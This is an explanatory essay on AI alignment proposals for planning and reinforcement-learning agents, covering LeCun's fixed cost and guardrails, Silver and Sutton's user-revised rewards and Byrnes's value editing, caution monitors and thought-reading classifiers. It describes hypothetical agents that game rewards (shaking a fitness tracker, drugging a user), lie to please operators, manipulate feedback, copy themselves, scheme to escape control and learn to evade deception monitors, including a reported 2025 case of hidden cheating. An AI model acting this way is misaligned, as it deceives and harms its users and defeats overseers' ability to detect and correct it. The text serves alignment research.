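A reader objected that the intrinsic cost wouldn't see raw video. LeCun's paper supports this objection, since the intrinsic cost takes as input the state of the world as the perception module or the world model represents it. Byrnes replied that using this input might make the scorer's errors less bad but would make the ratings harder to collect. For example, if the robot notices that someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the rating ought to depend on which of these the robot is attending to, and the workers would have to read that from a long list of numbers.

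He also asked how a frozen scorer could read a representation that keeps changing. Suppose one number in the world model tracks how happy people look, and the scorer has learned to reward it. As the world model keeps learning, that number might come to track how loudly people are talking. The unchanged scorer would then reward loud talking.

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, answered that immutability is a matter of degree. He suggested that designers could also make the upper levels of the world model learn very slowly, perhaps changing little over any five-year period, so that the cost module and the people watching it could keep up. This would help with the moving target, but an agent whose most abstract ideas barely changed for five years would have trouble doing original science, which is one of the main reasons to build it.

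Another reader proposed training a network on video to predict how a typical person would feel. A third explained that engineers could do this by taking the features a video predictor has already learned and training a simple classifier on them, using a modest number of examples with known feelings. Byrnes said that this was ordinary good practice and that he had assumed it from the start. It would make the scorer more accurate, but the people on the drip presumably feel blissful, so an accurate prediction of their feelings wouldn't count against the drugs.

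### Other drives in the same sum

Other terms in the intrinsic cost could also work against the kindness terms. A robot that dislikes a low battery and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to flatter them or get control of a charger. One that craves novelty has a reason to prevent people from boring it. Byrnes considers leaving such drives out, but thinks that curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all. He says that treating the robot well wouldn't be enough either, because kindness from others doesn't make a sociopath kind.

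Every part of the position paper is a sketch, but Byrnes thinks motives are different from the other missing details, because if researchers solve everything else first, they will know how to build a capable agent that doesn't care about people before they know how to build one that does. His argument seems right if the problem is as hard as he thinks. His critique gives good reasons to doubt one way of writing the social drives, but it doesn't show that every way would fail, and he says that kind people are decent evidence that a solution exists.

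### Leventov's Altruism Controller

The fullest attempt to repair LeCun's design is Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). (H-JEPA is a name for LeCun's architecture.) Leventov would add a module called the Altruism Controller, which tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from the kindness terms and how much from terms such as power, resources and novelty. The normal mix depends on the kind of plan. Practical terms should dominate when a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, but the happiness of the people around it should dominate when it plans its whole day.

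Suppose the kindness terms usually account for 70% of the appeal of a plan for the day, but only 10% of the appeal of a new plan. The controller would make the robot reconsider the plan at a more general level, or have the configurator adjust the part that proposes plans.

This could catch a robot that was about to put its battery ahead of its owners. It would do less about the plan to drug people, because nearly all of that plan's appeal comes from the kindness terms, so the mix would look excellent. Leventov also wants the controller to react to totally new situations, which might stop the plan, but then the robot's safety depends on how well the controller recognises that a situation is new.

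Leventov proposes guarding against errors in the scorer and the critic by adding critic components that would judge whether the robot's plans are sound by the standards of ethics, science, psychology and other disciplines. He admits that people disagree about these subjects, and he isn't sure that a network could learn them from examples. A commenter set the disagreement aside by supposing that only one opinionated person, Alice, mattered, but still had no idea what code to write.

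Leventov concedes that the modified design isn't provably safe, and says the same of most other practical approaches. The controller could fail, or the robot could tamper with it. But he writes that a robot able to tamper with the controller could also tamper with the "immutable" cost. He regards such tampering as a separate, unsolved problem. He also doubts that a robot torn between kindness and self-interest is so bad, since a perfectly obedient one would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

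### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun has since presented the same idea in terms of guardrails. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that such systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

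The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a stronger statement by LeCun, in which he disagrees with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LeCun argues that designers should give AI systems goals and build them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within the guardrails. He calls language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks this imitation is why language models behave as well as they do.

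In his statement, LeCun treats guardrails as constraints, but in his slides he treats them as terms in a sum of costs. Suppose bumping into a patient adds 6 to a robot's total cost but lets it bring her medicine sooner, which subtracts 8. A robot that minimizes the total will bump into her, while one with a constraint against bumping into people won't, however much time it would save.

Either way, the planner obeys the guardrail as the designers wrote it, which is an advantage if a sensor can measure what they care about. A limit on how hard an arm may push would mean nearly the same thing in a situation new to the robot. A guardrail against harming people would need something like Byrnes's scorer to recognise harm, and "by construction" the robot would then avoid whatever the scorer classified as harm, including its mistakes.

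Researchers have built planners around JEPA, the prediction method in LeCun's paper. JEPA predicts a compact representation of the next state instead of every pixel. According to *VJEPA* (2026), these planners typically search for actions that minimize a goal-related cost in that representation. The planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compares the predicted result of its actions with a target that it gets from a picture of the goal. This comparison corresponds to LeCun's task objective. A picture of a tidy table doesn't specify what the robot may break while tidying.

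Plain distance to a goal can also be a poor guide, since the search may get stuck where every small change looks worse. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) therefore shapes the representation so that distance stands for a learned estimate of the cost of reaching the goal. This makes the search easier, but the plan then depends more on a learned value, and planners tend to pick plans that such values wrongly rate as good.

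LeCun is now executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). On its website, the company promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but gives no cost function. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an architecture that learns both by watching and by acting, and switches between the two according to signals it generates itself. A part that generates such signals would, like the configurator, influence what the agent learns and when, so it matters who or what controls that part.

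### Letting users revise the reward

Silver and Sutton criticize how companies train language models. Usually a person rates an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover anything that the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of acting on the answer. An assistant that suggests a cake recipe would be rewarded based on how the cake tasted to the person who ate it, rather than on an expert's opinion of the recipe.

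Silver and Sutton recognise that an agent with a single grounded reward, such as profit, couldn't be steered towards whatever its user wanted. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they propose making the reward function a neural network. The network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input, and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, for example, the reward might be based on her exam results. The system then fine-tunes the network using her feedback on how satisfied she is. They call this bi-level optimization, because the system adjusts the reward function to please the user at the upper level, while the agent pursues whatever that function currently rewards at the lower level.

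Silver and Sutton present this as a safety benefit. If an agent is making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system. They say such corrections can "often" work, but with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. On a podcast, Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers.

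Byrnes read the proposal as two learning systems, one inside the other, though he wasn't sure he had understood it. The user has two big buttons, "good" and "bad". A small learner uses the button presses to choose weights for, say, 100 measurements, and the main agent pursues the weighted sum. Byrnes objected that every possible setting of the weights would produce a dangerous agent, so a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

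An example with two measurements illustrates his point. Suppose a fitness agent's reward is a weighted sum of the steps and hours of sleep that the user's tracker records, each scaled so that a normal healthy day scores 1. The agent could also raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or drugging the user so that she sleeps for 16 hours.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward, weights 0 and 1 |
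|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach the user | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shake the tracker | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Drug the user | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At first the agent shakes the tracker. When the user complains, all the weight in the reward function moves from steps to sleep. The agent then drugs her, and she can't press "bad" while she is asleep. No split of the weight between steps and sleep would make coaching the best plan, because any weight on steps favours shaking the tracker and putting all of it on sleep favours drugging her.

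A third measurement, such as the user's distress, might rule out both tricks, but Byrnes expects the agent would then manipulate that signal by changing either the user or how the system measures her distress. For the Spanish learner, he imagines an agent that steals money and copies itself in case either helps her, or bribes whoever runs the exam. These examples don't prove that every combination of 100 measurements is bad. But Silver and Sutton don't name a safe one, and Byrnes invites them to write it down so that he can look for the loophole.

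### Feedback as a product that works

A commenter on Byrnes's reply was more hopeful. The commenter argued that an agent that learned to write papers that looked good but were wrong wouldn't be much use, so companies would have to solve the problem of agents gaming their rewards before they could build anything very capable.

Byrnes answered that companies could get around this, without solving it, by giving someone a reward button to press only when he was sure he wouldn't regret it. Someone who told an AI to earn a billion dollars could wait to press the button until the money was in the bank and he had checked where it came from. Byrnes compares this to getting someone hooked on a drug that only you can make. It would work until the AI could take the button. He doesn't think it would work for alignment research, because the AI would learn to produce arguments that convince people, and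 people in that field are often convinced by wrong ones.

The commenter thought that in many fields checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so rewards of this kind could accomplish a lot. The disagreement matters for Silver and Sutton's design because their users can only correct what they notice.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this kind of learning. Sequoia Capital's investment announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a system that uses no pre-training or human data. If the company builds such a system, it won't have the habits that language models pick up from human writing, so any concern for people will have to come from its reward function.

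### What each design locks

| | LeCun | Silver and Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The terms of the intrinsic cost | The procedure that turns feedback into changes in the reward |
| Learned | World model, critic and policy, plus the kindness scorer before the designers freeze it (on Byrnes's reading) | World model, value function, policy and the reward function itself |
| Who can change what counts as good | Designers, in advance; the configurator can change the weights later | Users, through feedback, and anyone who can influence them, including the agent |
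| More exposed to | A mistake in the cost that nobody can correct later | Feedback that the agent has manipulated, or that comes too late |

LeCun's fixed cost module would stop a user from gradually teaching the system to enjoy something terrible, whether she chose to or the agent persuaded her. Silver and Sutton's agent has no such protection, but its users could correct a reward function that turned out to be wrong. In LeCun's design, users couldn't make that correction. Engineers would have to replace the cost module, and since LeCun wants to rule out external modification, they might have to build a new robot.

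The critic is a weak point in both designs. Silver and Sutton's agent would also use learned estimates to judge the long-term results of its plans, and each change to its reward function would leave those estimates out of date. If the user corrected the fitness agent on Monday, its value function might keep favouring the paint shaker until further experience had updated it. LeCun's critic is easier to train because its target is fixed, but it would learn any mistakes in that target as thoroughly as the rest.

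## Proposals for shaping or restricting the learned values

LeCun, Silver and Sutton all try to get good behaviour by choosing good rewards and letting the critic learn from them. But if learned values determine which plan the agent follows, programmers might do better to set those values themselves.

### Editing the value function

Byrnes introduces this idea with a story about the moon. Suppose a teenager's greatest hero tells her that the moon is the best thing there is, and she is so struck that she comes to love it. She may spend more evenings looking at the moon, collect moon-themed cards and volunteer for a lunar mission, and she will oppose any villain who wants to blow it up. The concept of the moon has gained a high value, and every thought containing that concept takes on some of it, so nobody has to teach her to value these things one by one. Byrnes grants that calling the moon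 good makes little sense, since it is neither an action nor a state of the world, but people attach values to bare concepts all the time.

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), he proposes doing the same to an AGI with the concept of human flourishing:

1. Train the AGI until it has the concept, which it will need in order to understand people.
2. Find the pattern of activity that stands for the concept, for example by recording what is active when someone in a video says the words.
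3. Check the pattern by studying when it is active and what it connects to.
4. Edit the value function to give this pattern a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

Seth Herd's version follows from his view that human preferences are mostly the output of a critic. He would prompt the system to think about helping people get what they want, then raise the weights from whatever concepts were active. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* calls Byrnes's plan one of the two best available. The "taxes" are the extra costs of making a system safe. The paper also warns that "promising but untested" plans can give developers an excuse to proceed at full speed.

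If the edit worked, it would fix misplaced credit at once. The report-writing AI ended its training with a weight of 0.75 on "the operator is pleased" and 0.25 on "the report is accurate". A programmer who could find both concepts could set the weights to 0 and 1, without designing experiences in which one concept applies and the other doesn't. Cancelling the audit would then score 0 instead of 0.75. The AI would no longer be drawn to the plan, but it wouldn't be averse to it, because the edit attaches no value to audits.

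### Is it the right concept?

The pattern in step 2 might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", or a person saying them in a video, rather than human flourishing itself. Byrnes accepts this objection and offers step 3 as his answer, but step 3 depends on better tools for reading neural networks.

Byrnes chose the concept of flourishing partly because it is easier to find than a concept such as "I am being honest". An agent could dislike a video of Alice deceiving Bob without disliking its own deception. To find the agent's concept of its own honesty, the programmers would have to catch it being sincerely honest, but it might behave the same way if it were only pretending. He calls this the first-person problem. One reader suggested showing the AI videos of itself, labelled by people as honest or not. That might teach it which agent the labels are about, but people would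 label any lie they missed as honest.

John Wentworth, who researches how minds form abstractions, is more hopeful that a machine's concepts will resemble ours. In his account, a natural concept summarizes information that many parts of the world share. For example, the light outside one house predicts the light across town, and "daytime" names what they have in common. Different learners should therefore arrive at similar concepts. Byrnes doubts that this will lead to proofs about what an AGI wants. He expects human and machine concepts to match only roughly, with each having some that the other lacks.

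Researchers have tried something like steps 2 and 4 in a small agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained a program to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the program sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In 2023 Turner and colleagues found eleven channels in its network that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in those channels, they could partly steer the program to other places. This shows that people can locate a learned goal in a network and alter it. However, they edited the part that chose actions, not a critic's values, and cheese is a much simpler concept than flourishing.

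A commenter on Byrnes's plan raised a different worry, that people often value a shallow stand-in for what they say they want. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, which makes a muscle look bigger without making it stronger. People who value harmony may avoid every argument and end up with less harmony. If a friend points this out, they judge the advice by the mistaken value, so the mistake tends to persist. Byrnes replied that the comment conflated several problems, and that a bodybuilder doesn't have to want real muscle. The worry still applies to an edited AGI, which would protect a badly chosen value as readily as a good one.

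### What happens after the edit

Editing the value function doesn't change the rewards. Suppose the programmers have set the AI's weights to 1 for accuracy and 0 for pleasing the operator, and its learning rates are still 0.1 and 0.3. In each round it writes one report with bad news, for which the operator gives a reward of −1, and one with good news, for which he gives 1. At first it reports both accurately.

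| Rounds since the edit | Weight of "accurate" | Weight of "pleased" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

In the sixth round, a false report that pleases him scores higher than an accurate one that doesn't, and the AI lies.

The programmers could prevent this by freezing the value function after the edit, but like the frozen kindness scorer, it couldn't adapt when the AGI's concepts changed. Even if they never changed, no future would match the concept perfectly, and an AGI searching for the closest match might stop human society from ever changing. It might also decide that simulated people in a video game were a closer match than anything it could achieve with real people.

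Freezing the values would also make the agent less capable. An AGI that valued nothing but flourishing would have to work out each time why it should recharge its battery. Byrnes would therefore let useful steps gain some value of their own. He hopes the AGI would still value flourishing much more, but admits that it might reflect on its life and decide to pursue the useful steps instead.

One commenter thought that an agent that already behaved well might protect its good values from drifting, for example by staying in the kinds of situation that bring them out. Byrnes asked how anyone could infer good values from good behaviour. The commenter was thinking mainly of language models and had no view on whether the idea held for agents like Byrnes's.

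Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, which makes him more optimistic than some of his colleagues. As he understands it, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares is at least 90% sure that a first attempt would not come close to the intended goal. But in *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes writes that he really doesn't like how the plan clashes with continual learning. He is also uneasy about giving a powerful agent motives unlike those of any creature that has ever lived.

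### Stopping at unfamiliar plans

Programmers could stop the agent from acting where its values are least reliable, instead of trying to get every value right. A monitoring program would watch the agent's thoughts for signs that a plan lies outside the agent's experience. When the program found such a sign, it would force the plan's valence to be negative, and the agent would drop the plan.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting cases that a learned concept doesn't clearly fit. A learned concept is a bundle of associations, and in strange cases they conflict. For example, talking a man out of his belief in a false god matches some of what people mean by "helpful" and clashes with the rest. A simple program might be able to detect the conflict without understanding it.

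Making an AGI freeze when a plan looks unfamiliar would guard against untried plans but do little about misplaced credit. The report-writing AI has seen pleased operators many times, so a false report that pleases the operator might not look unfamiliar. The proposal also conflicts with the reason for building an AGI, which is to come up with things nobody has tried. Byrnes doesn't mind if an early AGI sometimes freezes, as long as nobody relies on it in an emergency such as an aeroplane fire. But if it froze all the time, he expects that its programmers would reduce its caution until it did something useful.

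Suppose 100 unfamiliar plans come up and one of them would be catastrophic. If the programmers relax the monitor until half the plans get through, there is a 50% chance that the catastrophic plan is among them, unless harmful plans tend to look stranger than harmless ones.

The agent could ask the programmers instead of refusing. In the crudest version, the monitor shuts the agent down and prints out its internal activity. The programmers then work out what it was thinking and assign a value by hand. Byrnes doubts they would have the tools or staff to do this as often as needed. An image classifier can show a person the puzzling picture, but an AGI's puzzling thought might be billions of numbers.

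A cleverer agent could explain its own difficulty if it wanted to. That wish would be another learned value, and it could fail in unusual cases, such as when the supervisor is drunk or dead, or when the agent asks a leading question. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that a roughly helpful agent will want to correct its remaining errors, and so will move towards being properly helpful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, thinks that powerful agents will care about outcomes in a way that conflicts with accepting correction. Byrnes disagrees with both. He thinks an agent could care about both outcomes and staying correctable, but that if its idea of what people want began to drift, nothing would correct the drift.

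Asking also works only if someone thinks of the right question. Wentworth imagines an inventor who designs a cheap fusion generator for his garage and never asks whether the design would also make it easy to build a bomb. The inventor knows his values but has missed a fact about the world, and an AGI could do the same.

Byrnes also suggests a more selective caution that uses several safety assessors for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Adding up their scores would be risky. An ordinary plan that scores 0.9 on each of three assessors totals 2.7, while a bizarre plan that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 30 totals 30.2. Capping each score at 1 would reduce the bizarre plan's total to 1.2, below the ordinary plan's. The agent could also reject any plan that scores below some minimum on any assessor.

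Of these proposals, caution is the most similar to methods already used in working programs. The simulated robots that scored each plan by the lowest of ten value functions were cautious in a similar way, and on most tasks this recovered the reward they had lost by planning. But the experiment tested how well the robots collected reward, and they had no goals of their own for caution to restrain.

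### Rewards that see only behaviour

Neither caution nor editing changes what the agent is rewarded for. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in use today is behaviorist, meaning that it ignores what the agent is thinking. Curiosity rewards are an exception, because whether something is new depends on what the agent already knows. He argues that behaviorist rewards lead to scheming, in which the agent pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm.

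His argument builds on the problem of undetected lies. Suppose an AI gets a reward for saying things it believes. Sooner or later it will get the same reward for saying something it is only 95% sure of, and then something it is 90% sure of. It ends up valuing the act of saying things rather than believing them. The people who grade its behaviour also make mistakes, so it gets rewards for small deceptions. It may leave out a detail that was barely worth mentioning, then write vaguely about something that matters, then cover its tracks, with each step only slightly worse than the last. An AI that has learned in this way to like undetected misconduct would also like the idea of secretly sending out a copy of itself to gather resources.

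Byrnes reached this conclusion by writing a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, without knowing which would win. Early in the debate, the pessimist claimed that the AGI would want to seize its reward button. The optimist answered with a thought experiment in which an experimenter behind a one-way mirror uses a hidden brain implant to give a woman a jolt of reward whenever she looks at wispy clouds. She comes to like looking at them, and when the experimenter steps out and tells her about the implant, she doesn't instantly stop liking clouds and start wanting his remote control. Likewise, if programmers graded an AGI's emails out of its sight, the AGI might assign credit to sending a good email. This argument led the pessimist to give up the strong version of his claim.

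The optimist also suggested that an AGI with good values could avoid experiences that would corrupt it, as people avoid addictive drugs. The pessimist replied that the AGI couldn't learn the rules without sometimes breaking them, and that it would start getting away with small violations long before it was wise enough to avoid them.

The optimist's best argument, which came from Christiano, was that if graders punish clumsy concealment, an AI that starts out honest has no gradual path to skilled deception. For example, a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase can admit it, or he can buy an identical vase and tell an elaborate lie, but anything in between, such as hiding the pieces badly, gets him into trouble. The pessimist answered that small concealments often succeed. This seems right for details barely worth mentioning and less clear for anything bigger, so much depends on how well the graders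 check.

The optimist eventually conceded that the AGI would at best dislike cheating that people could see. Byrnes declared the pessimist the winner, but had the optimist complain at the end that the pessimist had stopped arguing as soon as he was ahead.

*Physics of RL* studies how reward-seeking emerges in a toy model. It starts from a similar hypothesis, that any pattern of thinking that accompanies high reward becomes more common during training.

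A commenter on the scheming post objected that people could build trust in stages, starting with a human who isn't scheming and using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next, slightly more capable one. Byrnes accepted the objection and revised the passage, though he doubts for other reasons that this approach would work.

### Rewarding thoughts

An alternative is a reward function that also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes that people have one. For example, someone may enjoy a green drink until she learns that it is made from human flesh, and then it disgusts her. Her disgust is an innate reaction to her new thoughts about the drink, since the drink itself is the same. Programmers could train small classifiers to recognise certain thoughts from an AI agent's internal activity and feed the results into its reward function.

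This could assign credit where the designers want it. In the earlier example, the agent's weights on "lying" and "getting caught" had to add up to −1. If a classifier recognised every lie, a lie that nobody else noticed would also bring −1, so the weights would have to be −1 for lying and 0 for getting caught. The penalty could also arrive when the agent first considered a plan, before it had done anything irreversible.

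A classifier that penalises deceptive thoughts would miss some of them, and training would favour the ones it missed. Suppose it recognises the thought "mislead the operator" but not the thought "spare him the details", and both lead to the same false report. The agent is penalised when it has the first thought and rewarded when it has the second, so before long it has only the second. It has learned to evade the classifier without intending to, and the programmers have lost their warning, because the classifier now flags nothing, just as if the agent were honest.

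Something like this has happened in a language model. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, and used another model to flag plans to cheat in its written reasoning. When they reduced the model's reward for flagged reasoning, a little of this training improved its behaviour. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning. Written reasoning is probably easier to disguise than internal activity, since a model can change its words without changing its plan. Byrnes's proposal depends on how much harder internal activity would be to disguise, which is an open question.

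Programmers could keep correcting the classifier, as innate signals keep correcting the Thought Assessors in Byrnes's model of the brain. But a classifier for lying would need examples of the agent's own lies, including the successful ones, which brings back the first-person problem.

Another option is to read the agent's thoughts without rewarding them. Byrnes suggests 30,000 assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, whose outputs would go to the programmers and not to the reward function. The agent would then get no reward for fooling the assessors. However, if the programmers retrained the agent whenever an assessor raised an alarm and stopped when the alarms stopped, they would still be selecting for thoughts that raise no alarm.

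These ideas could be tried at a small scale. A commenter on the scheming post proposed toy environments in which some agents get a penalty for internal activity that is initially linked to misbehaviour, to see how quickly agents with and without the penalty start to misbehave. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic documents to find out whose preferences a language model followed. The same method might show whether such a penalty had changed a model's motives or only its outward behaviour.

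### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes traces human honesty to innate social drives, so his preferred line of research is to learn how these drives work in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and to write something similar into an AGI's reward function.

The main difficulty is that innate circuits can't read a learned thought such as "my friend is sad". In Byrnes's tentative solution, crude innate detectors for things like faces and voices train an assessor to recognise when someone is thinking about a person. If that assessor is active while other assessors signal distress, the distress probably belongs to the other person, and the Steering Subsystem can trigger a feeling in response. He uses this to explain what he calls sympathy reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant to think about, and approval reward, which makes it pleasant to think that other people approve of us.

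Such drives would not prevent misplaced credit, since people have them and still blame the wrong twin. But they would keep correcting an agent's values throughout its life, even when nobody caught it misbehaving. They could also respond to plans the agent had never tried, because imagining a friend's pain would hurt. In entirely new cases, the agent would be about as reliable as a person. If someone offered to make computer copies of human minds, Byrnes supposes he would decide whether to care about them by looking for analogies, reading some philosophy and seeing which thoughts stirred his sympathy. Different people who did this would reach different answers.

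Human drives can also have bad effects. Byrnes's 2025 posts trace sympathy "from compassion to dehumanization" and approval "from norm-enforcement to status-seeking". If sympathy hurts only when we think of the sufferer as a person, we can sometimes get around the mechanism that reads our thoughts, and avoid the pain, by not thinking of them as one.

Byrnes has the impression that thousands of papers examine how the brain learns from rewards, but almost none directly examine what its reward function is. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he writes that his hypotheses need experimental data, especially wiring diagrams of the brain, "to ground the armchair hypothesizing". Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, agrees that some of the most relevant ideas for alignment will come from studying how the brain's innate part trains the rest.

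The strongest argument for giving an AI human social instincts is the example of humans themselves. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says these instincts seem to prove that a reward function can produce agents that aren't ruthless seekers of power. But his review of 2025 claims only that "at least a few humans turn out wise and kind". Many people with ordinary instincts turn out neither wise nor kind, so a company that copied the instincts would not know in advance how its AI would turn out. The company would have some advantages over evolution. For example, a reader of the series pointed out that programmers could pause an AI partway through its training and change it, which nobody can do with a child.

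Byrnes's biggest worry about giving an AGI something like human social instincts is that they may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives, even as an adult, among people of roughly equal power. A person who treats everyone badly soon runs short of friends and help, but an AGI that could think much faster than people and make copies of itself might need neither. At the end of 2025, Byrnes said he didn't yet know what would happen if someone built an AGI with such instincts.
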